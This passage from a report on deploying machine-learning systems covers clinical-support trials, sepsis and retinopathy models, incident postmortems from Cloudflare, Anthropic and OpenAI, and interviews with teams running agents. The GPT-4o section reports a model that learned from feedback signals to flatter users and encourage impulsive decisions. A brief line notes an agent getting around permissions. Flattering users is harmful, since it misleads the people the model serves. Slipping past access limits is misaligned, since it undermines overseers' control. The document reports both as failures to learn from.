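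*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda, with patients' health as the main outcome. Between April and July 2025, the researchers followed patients of 103 clinicians for 14 days to see whether treatment failed. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

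In the raw figures, failure was slightly less common in the control group, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Adjustment could reverse the small raw difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. If clinics with sicker patients had more patients in the tool group, the raw figures would make the tool look less effective than it was.

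The trial was too small to detect the benefit one might reasonably expect. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 13%, the same as the reduction in treatment errors in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.74%. A trial would need roughly 43,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the effect at between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

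Clinicians with the tool again kept better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, they had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, leads with this improvement and then reports that patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly. Better records may lead to better health over a longer period, but the 14-day follow-up was too short to show this.

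Clinicians still didn't use much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it to be unjustified. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to increase use, so its results show how the tool performed under ordinary conditions at Penda, not what it could achieve if clinicians always followed good advice.

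The model cost about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, which would more than cover the cost of the model, though not necessarily the cost of building and maintaining the software. If the bank's case-note assistant is similarly cheap, it might be worth keeping for a small benefit, but only if reading its advice doesn't take much of the investigators' time.

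### A sepsis model that improved after local retraining

Many hospitals switch on a model for everyone at once, so researchers can only compare its predictions with what later happened to patients. These follow-up studies can still reveal a large gap between a model's performance in its developer's tests and in actual use. The best-known example concerns a sepsis prediction model sold by Epic, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals.

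A common measure for such models is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its first version. In *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 over about 38,000 hospital stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

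Michigan's result fits a wider pattern. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) also covers four other Epic models, including ones that predict readmissions and missed appointments. Performance in outside tests was generally lower than Epic had reported and varied a lot between hospitals.

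*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible causes, one of which is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model could raise its score after the doctor had noticed the problem. This would improve the model's results on stored data but do little for the patient.

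Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that hospitals train this version on data from their own patients, and that it predicts sepsis as defined by an international set of clinical criteria. The second version also uses a more flexible kind of model, which combines many decision trees.

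Wong and colleagues tested the newer version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported the developer's figures. The first version ran silently on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84. Comparing the two versions on the same patients is stronger than comparing the new results with those from 2021, because it rules out the possibility that the patients had become easier to predict.

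The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or flood its staff with alerts. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, about twice the share for the first version. Staff still had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours, because such cases are rare and, by Bayes' theorem, rarity lowers the share of alerts that are correct.

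The 60% figure also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against using the model's scores in that hour if a basic blood count isn't available. These patients ranged from 10% of sepsis cases at Emory to 30% at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 54% of cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. A hospital might catch more cases without changing the model by doing blood counts faster.

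A live model can also influence the labels used to judge it. The study's definition of sepsis required an order for a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a borderline patient, that patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

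The same problem makes it risky to judge a model by comparing death rates before and after its introduction. Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients die each year. Alerts then lead doctors to test more people and find 200 mild cases they would have missed before, of whom 2 die. The death rate falls from 10% to 8.5% even if the alerts save nobody. A randomised trial can avoid this by comparing deaths among all patients, whether or not a doctor diagnosed sepsis. Hospitals know that the model predicts sepsis better than its predecessor, but Wong and colleagues did not measure its effect on deaths.

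### Photographs that never got a diagnosis

A model can also cause trouble by rejecting too many cases, even if it is accurate on every case it accepts. Google's model for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease in the seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, grades photographs of the retina. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. All the images analysed were gradable, meaning clear enough for a diagnosis.

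Clinics can't choose only clear images. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a deep learning system. The system rejected about a fifth of the images. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that lighting varied between clinics and affected image quality, and that nurses could be frustrated when the system rejected an image they thought was readable.

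Under the original rules, a patient with an ungradable image automatically got a referral to an eye specialist. For some patients this meant unnecessary travel, a missed day of work and worry about a disease they might not have. The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed the image and the patient's medical records to decide whether a referral was necessary.

A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), followed patients through screening at several sites in the national programme. The deep learning system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease, compared with 95.5% for the specialists.

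Those figures leave out the effect of the rule on rejected images, which can cause more unnecessary referrals than the model's mistakes do. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and the system rejects the images of 200, with the same share of disease among them. At the later study's rates, it wrongly flags about 33 of the 720 healthy patients whose images it accepts. If the clinic refers everyone with a rejected image, it also sends 180 healthy people to a specialist, more than five times as many. Better lighting might therefore prevent more unnecessary referrals than a more accurate model would.

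In the later study, the system and the specialists assessed the same patients, so the study is good evidence about which was more accurate. But it had no control group of patients screened without the system, so it can't show whether faster results led more people to get treatment. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, lists that kind of benefit among the questions the study left unanswered.

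### Several changes at once

The gap between test and use narrowed in some of these cases, but usually after several changes. Epic's second version used a new kind of model and a new definition of sepsis, and it was trained on each hospital's own patients. All four health systems in the follow-up had done this local training, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model works without it. A hospital that skips the training to save money can't assume it will get the same results.

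Penda's clinicians got coaching and faster software within weeks of each other. A trial could separate the effects of the tool and the coaching by randomly assigning clinicians to get the tool, coaching on common mistakes, both, or neither. But the first study had only 106 clinicians, so each of the four groups would have about 26, and a few unusually good or careless clinicians could distort the result.

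Random assignment also doesn't explain why a model succeeded or failed. Booking.com's A/B tests showed that better models often failed to bring in more business, but left several possible explanations open. In the Oxford trial, the researchers had to read conversations to find out that people left out symptoms. Penda's staff discovered the slow warnings by standing next to clinicians, and Google's researchers learned about the lighting by visiting clinics. A team can't use these observations to measure how much a problem affects results, but it can use them to decide what to change before running another trial.

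Follow-up studies also cover a wider range of places. Penda's trial took place in one private network of city clinics that already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback, so the tool may have helped less there than in a clinic without such checks. Wong and colleagues could compare four health systems because they only had to collect scores and outcomes. They found differences between hospitals that a trial in a single hospital would have missed, including the thresholds of 14 and 37.

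## Incident reports from running systems

Trials measure a model's average performance over weeks or months. When a system breaks, engineers write an incident report, or postmortem, that traces the failure from its trigger to its repair.

### Fifteen years of outages at Google

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience with one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. It classifies outages by whether the cause was specific to machine learning and whether it came from the pipeline being distributed, meaning that many computers share the work and have to coordinate. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

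*Notes on machine learning in product* gives the number of outages as 96. People who cite the talk usually say that 60 of them (62.5%) had nothing to do with machine learning, which leaves 37.5% that did. But *Demystifying ML in Production*, a later talk by the Google engineer McGlohon, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30% and the share inherent to distributed systems at 40%. The figures may differ because some outages involved machine learning without being inherent to it. By either count, fewer than half of the outages were attributed to machine learning.

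The ordinary causes McGlohon lists would be familiar to anyone who runs a large website: releases that nobody had properly checked, overloaded servers, and systems that interacted in unexpected ways.

The series probably undercounts faults in the models, because a team can only write a postmortem about something it noticed. A pipeline that stops sets off alarms within minutes, but Gap's clothing-size model gave bad answers for three and a half years and would not have appeared in any list of outages during that time.

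A common type of change can also cause most of the outages even if each change is unlikely to cause one. Suppose a team makes 1,000 ordinary software changes and 20 model changes in a year, and 10 of the ordinary changes and 5 of the model changes cause outages. Ordinary changes then cause two thirds of the outages, but a model change is 25 times as likely to cause one. Nobody has published how many changes of each kind Google made over the period of its 96 outages.

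### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and one of its products detects bots. A machine learning model scores each request, and website owners can block requests that look automated. The model needs a file that lists its features. Bot operators change their methods quickly, so a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to every machine in the network.

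According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed database permissions at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. The change let users see the details of underlying tables that they could previously use but not list. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned many columns twice, and the file grew to more than 200 features.

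The software that reads the file sets aside memory in advance for at most 200 features, which had seemed generous when the model used about 60. (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled, but twice 60 is only 120, so one of these figures must be loose.)

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one. The new version crashed when it read the long file, and visitors saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people, with no error to explain it.

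The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and an automated test detected them at 11:31. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services from outside, also puts the start at about 11:30. But the team wasn't confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. Engineers were applying the permissions change to the database a few machines at a time, so every five minutes the query produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which machine ran it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, also happened to go down.

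During Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019, the team stopped producing new files at 14:24 and then restored an old one by hand. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30.

Any offline evaluation of the bot model would have missed this fault because the model's accuracy had not changed since the day before, but a test that loaded the new file on a single machine would have found it immediately.

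### Anthropic's three serving faults

In August and early September 2025, three faults made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers to some users without producing an error page. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), explains that Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, each of which needs its own adjustments.

The longest-lasting fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread load among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so someone whose first message went to the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too.

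About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message misrouted. Even a 0.8% misrouting rate could affect that many users. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Sticky routing probably made the errors more concentrated, with some users getting a long run of poor answers and others none. At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests made through Amazon's cloud were misrouted, so a test through that route would have found almost nothing.

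On 25 August a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began to corrupt some output. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the setting back on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for a chip. A language model picks its next token from the most probable candidates. Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find these quickly, which could make mistakes among the least probable tokens. Under some conditions, the compiled version dropped the most probable token instead, a more serious error than the rounding differences between busy and quiet servers.

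Engineers had seen a related problem in December 2024 and added a workaround, which also happened to hide the compiler fault. In late August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, and the compiler fault began to affect live answers. Whether it appeared depended on the batch size and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

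Anthropic's standard evaluations missed the decline users reported. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still finish a test task after a bad token. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints rose on 29 August, but nobody connected them with that day's change in load balancing. Anthropic thanked users in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the faults.

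Underwood (2021), in *ML Outage Fable*, warned that many failures of model quality are "detected first in public". He was head of reliability at Anthropic by the time of these faults, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes his apology for a "rough summer". It also quotes a criticism from the programmer Mike Hearn, who noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault only prints its results, and that the company planned to rely on more evaluations of the model. An ordinary software test would compare the approximate method's top token with the exact method's and fail if they differed, without judging the quality of an answer. It would still have to run on the right chip with the right batch size, because this fault appeared only under certain conditions.

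### Three changes to Claude Code

Users complained again in March and April 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Users found Claude Code less capable after the change. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at the default. On 7 April, it reversed the change.

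A small drop in an internal test score can mean a larger loss for someone who uses the tool all day. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, running a different model at low effort reduced its consistency far more than its single-try score. Anthropic doesn't report whether its tests measured this kind of consistency.

On 26 March, engineers released a change meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the servers had discarded their temporary copy of the conversation and would have to process it again. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user returned, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. Claude continued the task without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and used tools oddly. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing stored text, which Anthropic believes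 is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

This change passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. To trigger the bug, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it. Two unrelated experiments also interfered with attempts to reproduce the bug. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions. The team needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. When Anthropic later gave its models the faulty code with all the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't.

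The last change was to the prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so engineers added an instruction to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. They had found no loss in performance during several weeks of internal testing. After the release on 16 April, the team ran a wider set of evaluations with individual lines of the prompt removed, and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. The bank would run the same risk if it added "be brief" to its prompt, and it would have far fewer tests to detect the loss.

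These changes affected different users at different times, and two of them overlapped for almost two weeks, so from outside they looked like a general, intermittent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's incident in April 2025 differs from the others because the fault was in what the model had learned. A new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

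OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

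The finished model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy, so the company had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

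The A/B test measured thumbs-up ratings, direct comparisons between answers, and patterns of use. The thumbs-up ratings, at least, had the same weakness as in training, because a model that learns to earn them by flattering people will also earn them during the test. Booking.com could count bookings when clicks proved misleading, but OpenAI had no simple way to measure whether a conversation had been good for someone.

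OpenAI released the update to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Would staged release have helped?

The faults lasted from hours to a month before being repaired. The table leaves out Claude Code's lower reasoning effort, which was a deliberate trade-off.

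| Fault | What users could see | Time until the main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare's feature file | Error pages | 3 hours |
| Claude Code's length limits | Slightly worse code | 4 days |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Flattery | 5 days |
| Claude's corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English text | 8 days |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | Forgetfulness after an idle hour | 15 days |
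| Claude's routing error | Worse answers for some users | 30 days |

Obvious faults mostly ended sooner. The length limits are an exception, probably because Anthropic was already investigating other complaints when it introduced them.

A staged release limits the damage if the fault appears in the small group that gets the new version first, and if somebody is measuring what goes wrong. Cloudflare already released its software this way. *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan following the outage, describes how new software goes first to employees, then to customers on free plans, and then to a growing share of everyone else. If a measurement looks wrong, the system automatically goes back to the old version. But Cloudflare treated the feature file as configuration, and configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds.

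Sending the file through the software system would very likely have prevented most of the outage. The first few machines would have crashed, and the rest would have kept the previous file. Machines with the old traffic software would not have crashed, so the system would have had to check their scores as well as their errors, but a sudden run of zeros is easy to detect.

The permissions change that started the incident was released gradually, but this did not help because the harm appeared in a different product. The alternation between good and bad files also made the cause harder to find. On 5 December, less than three weeks later, another instant configuration change interrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The company planned to be releasing all configuration changes in stages by the end of March 2026.

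Rolling out a feature file in stages takes time, and a bot detector is easier to fool when its file is an hour old. Cloudflare therefore also planned better fallbacks. If the traffic software had ignored the bad file and used safe default values, or let requests through without a proper bot score, websites would have stayed up with somewhat weaker protection. The bank also has to choose a fallback for when its fraud model doesn't respond, and that choice is easier to make in advance.

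Staged release would have helped less with Anthropic's routing error. The company already sent new versions to small groups first, but this error affected only 0.8% of requests at first and grew because of a later change to a different part of the system. Tests on the live servers would have helped more, provided that engineers tested each group of servers separately.

Suppose an ordinary server completes 80% of a set of test tasks, and a server set up for long texts completes 70%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, overall success falls by 0.08 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, engineers would need to run almost 4 million tasks before the misrouting began and as many after. If 16% of requests were misrouted, they would need about 10,000 each time. But if they compare the two groups of servers directly, they need only about 290 tasks on each. Anthropic has since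 decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also checks new releases for unexpected characters, which would have caught the Thai and Chinese text with little effort.

For Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual releases and "soak periods", during which a change stays with a small group before going further. A 30-minute soak period could not have revealed a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Even a week might not have been enough if the team had looked only at averages across all sessions, since most sessions may never have been idle for that long. To catch the bug, the team would have had to compare resumed sessions on the new version with resumed sessions on the old one.

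The length limits needed more testing before release. If a model completes 80% of tasks with one prompt and 77% with another, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 2,900 tasks per prompt, or fewer if both prompts are run on the same tasks. A bank with 50 test cases would have to read the notes instead.

OpenAI first released the update to a small group, and the update passed that test. A larger A/B test with the same measurements would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the flattering responses. A test for sycophancy, or a rule letting the expert testers block the release, might have prevented it. OpenAI has since adopted both. The rollback worked well because the previous version was still available, and users had it back about a day after OpenAI decided to restore it.

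Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, give two reasons why staged release is harder with models than with ordinary software. A model's behaviour depends on what users do, which changes over time, so a team may need to monitor a new version for longer than its release schedule allows. Companies also run several models and experiments at once, and these can affect each other so much that no stable version is left for comparison. The experiment that hid Claude Code's bug is an example of this interference.

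Rollback can be harder too. Engineers can usually rebuild an ordinary program in minutes, but retraining a large model can take months and cost millions of dollars, so a company has to keep the old model ready for use and know which data, settings and instructions belonged to it. A customer who rents the model can't do any of this. Murphy and Underwood point out that nothing guarantees "GPT-4o" at 18:16 is the same system as "GPT-4o" at 16:18. The bank can keep its own test cases and run them regularly, but if the supplier makes the model worse, the bank can only complain or switch.

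### Failures reported by people who run open models

A company can avoid unannounced changes by downloading an open model and running it on its own machines, but it then has to handle the other problems a supplier would have handled. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported on the models' public code pages before late April 2025. Two people independently classified each report and agreed on almost all of them.

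In 61% of the reports, the program had crashed. In 34%, it ran but produced bad output, such as garbled text or endless repetition. The rest were about programs that froze or ran very slowly. One ran six to seven times slower inside a container, a standard package for moving software between machines.

The environment in which the model ran was the most common cause of failures, at about 45%, often because software libraries had incompatible versions. Users' settings caused another 25%, for example when someone allowed longer texts than the memory could hold. The environment and settings were also the most likely causes of bad output. Faults in the code that splits text into tokens, or that marks where a message begins and ends, caused 17% of the bad output but only about 2% of the crashes.

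Yu and colleagues conclude that the main reliability problems come from the deployment software and its settings rather than from flaws in the models. The Google series supports this conclusion, and the agreement strengthens it somewhat because the two studies cover such different systems. But Yu and colleagues' method favours this result. They searched for reports using words like "error", "crash" and "exception", along with more general ones such as "incorrect" and "problem", so they would have missed a user who wrote only that the answers had become worse. Their main categories of cause also do not include models that ran correctly but had learned the wrong thing, as GPT-4o had.

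Many of these failures also happened during setup, so they may have ended some projects before they had any users. A survey might count such a project as an abandoned proof of concept. A manager who heard that "the AI didn't work" would have little reason to suspect a mismatch between two libraries.

Of the 705 failures users reported, 449 involved Qwen and 86 involved DeepSeek. This doesn't show that Qwen was less reliable, because the study didn't count the people who ran each model without trouble.

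### Incidents without a published report

Companies decide which incidents to describe in public. Cloudflare could hardly have stayed silent about an outage that put error pages on its customers' websites, and Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their reports after users had complained. A bank whose fraud model missed fraudulent payments for a month would have good reasons not to publish a report, including that criminals would read it.

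The companies also wrote the published accounts themselves. Anthropic insists it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot see the records that would confirm this. Still, the reports include admissions that a company mainly interested in its image could have left out, such as OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers. Anthropic's report also included enough technical detail for Hearn to criticise the company's tests.

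Other incidents go unreported because nobody notices them. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the machine learning practitioners who responded did not monitor how their models performed in live use.

Incident reports also don't show how often changes go wrong, since they rarely mention the changes that went well. Cloudflare's report is a partial exception, because a file every five minutes is about 105,000 a year, and almost all of them must have caused no trouble. The process was extremely reliable per file, which may be why nobody had put it through the stages that software had to pass. Anthropic and OpenAI don't say how many changes they release, so readers can't work out from their reports whether a new line in a prompt is riskier than a new version of a model.

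## Interviews with the people who deploy models

Companies publish few incident reports, but the people who run their systems will often talk to researchers who promise not to name them. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents between April and November 2025. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a "deployed" system, which in this study means one in production or a pilot.

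Every survey question was optional, so the main findings have quite different bases:

| Finding about deployed agents | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Run at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Use off-the-shelf models without further training | 70% | 20 interviews |
| Have people check the outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Have no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviews |
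| Technical performance is the hardest problem | 38% | 29 survey answers |

The 74% figure represents 23 of 31 respondents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues write that these agents depend "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could tick every method they used, and 52% ticked using a model to grade outputs. The survey therefore shows that human checking is common. The interviews are better evidence that it matters most, since every interviewed team that used a model as a grader also had people review its work.

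Most of the interviewed teams relied on A/B tests, user complaints and monitoring instead of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers), often because a benchmark was too hard to build. One team, whose agent handles insurance approvals, learns of a mistake only when somebody loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. Two teams had spent months collecting and labelling test data.

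The study reports reliability as the top difficulty, but respondents could not rank it separately. They ranked five groups of problems, and the top group also includes speed, computing costs and coping with more users. None of the five covers a manager picking the wrong project or a budget running out, so respondents could not rank those first.

### How teams limit their agents

These agents reached users despite their reliability problems mainly because their developers limited what they could do. In 16 of the 20 cases, people set the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but can't change the order or add tasks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in a sandbox, a copy of the system where mistakes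 do no harm.

A limit on steps helps because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes ten steps without a mistake 82% of the time, but 50 steps only 36% of the time. A person who checks the work after every ten steps can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

Teams also restricted what their agents could access. Six gave them read-only access. One of these agents investigates faults in running software, writes a report and proposes a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams used sandboxes, and one put a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the real system. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the employee using it, but found that the agent could get around them when a tool and a document had conflicting permissions.

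The bank could likewise let its case-note assistant read payment histories and draft notes, but not block cards. An investigator can wait a minute for a note, and 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond. A fraud check at the till must finish in about a tenth of a second, which is too fast for a person to review it.

The exact percentages are probably out of date, because the interviewed teams were using older models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. By May 2026, Sumner's agents could spend 11 days translating Bun into another programming language. But Bun had more than a million automatic checks, and Pan and colleagues found that coding agents were unusual in having tests that could quickly confirm their work. Step limits have probably loosened most for coding tasks with such tests, and less for insurance approvals.

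### Why some teams keep an old model after an upgrade

Switching to a better model can make a working agent worse, because the team has spent months adjusting its prompts, harness and tests to the old model's behavior, and the new model behaves differently. Pan and colleagues found that some teams therefore kept the old model running alongside the new one.

Suppose the bank's old model tends to leave out dates, so the prompt contains three instructions to include them. The harness takes the first date in each note as the date of the disputed payment. The new model follows instructions more closely and opens every note with today's date. The notes are better, but the harness files them under the wrong day. The bank can keep the old model for case notes while it repairs the harness, and use the new one for other work.

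This costs money because the bank has to test and maintain two versions. It also works only as long as the supplier keeps offering the old model. Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash while Kelly and colleagues were still preparing their test.

Nobody knows how common the practice is. In the survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, but teams also combine models to save money on simple tasks or to handle speech. Teams also told the interviewers that they avoided training a model further on their own data, partly because they would have to repeat the work for each new version.

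### What engineers described

Engineers described similar habits in earlier interviews, before most companies had agents. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports on 18 engineers who looked after live models in 2021 and 2022, for products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and banking services. It is the final version of *Operationalizing Machine Learning*.

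The paper's title paraphrases an engineer at a cloud-computing company. Ten of the 18 engineers interviewed described releasing new models in stages, because they didn't trust offline tests to predict live behaviour. The researchers had expected companies to automate most of this process. Retraining was often automatic, but engineers still read the results themselves and decided whether a model should go on to the next stage. At one small company, three people met every week to review the model's failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases for future tests.

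Monitoring was less successful. Engineers put alerts on individual features and predictions, and many of the alerts went off when nothing important was wrong. One engineer at a large company ignored most of them and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. Others silenced alerts altogether, which risks missing a real fault. One company with an advertising model was developing a second model to hide the types of alerts that engineers had rarely acted on. The second model should remove familiar false alarms, but it would have little basis for classifying alerts about a new kind of fault.

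When a live model made a mistake, engineers often added a rule instead of retraining the model. One model kept failing to recognise the name of Egypt's president, which has many spellings, so an engineer added a rule that looked for similar spellings. A chatbot's developers blocked any suggested reply that contained a time of day, because the model would invent opening hours. These rules accumulated, and one engineer said that removing them was too risky even after the model had improved, because nobody could be sure what else depended on them.

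Paleyes and colleagues reviewed published case studies rather than holding interviews. Their review, which first appeared in 2020, found problems at every stage, including before any model existed. To predict which buildings most needed an inspection, the Atlanta fire department's developers had to combine 12 datasets with different address formats. At Twitter, data about a user was spread across separate services, and some of it existed only in logs. Paleyes and colleagues chose not to rank the problems by severity, so their review shows where problems can occur but not where they are most common.

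A newer study, *It Comes in Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026), explains why so much work remains after a successful proof of concept. It is based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe between December 2024 and March 2025. All of them built their first versions in computational notebooks, documents in which a data scientist runs a few lines of code at a time and sees the result directly below. If a column is empty, the data scientist notices and fixes it. Nobody watches an automatic pipeline, so an engineer has to write a check that stops it when too many values are missing.

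Shome and colleagues list 23 changes that people make when turning a notebook into a live system, and argue that many of them replace this human attention. Even a tidy notebook would need these changes. The researchers add that making them is often more work than tidying the code, but this is only an impression, because they didn't measure anyone's hours.

### What managers described

Mailach and Siegmund (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, which draws on 66 hours of recorded talks and conversations. The 73 recordings came from an online community for people who deploy models, and date from April 2020 to May 2022. About 59% of the speakers were managers or other leaders, and about 23% were data scientists or engineers.

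The study describes 17 recurring patterns of failure and traces most of them to poor organisation. In a typical slow handover, data scientists give a model to another team that uses different programming languages and tools. One speaker described weeks of meetings and emails to help a colleague get a model running, then the same process for the next version. Sometimes the other team rewrites the whole model and has to prove that the new version behaves like the original.

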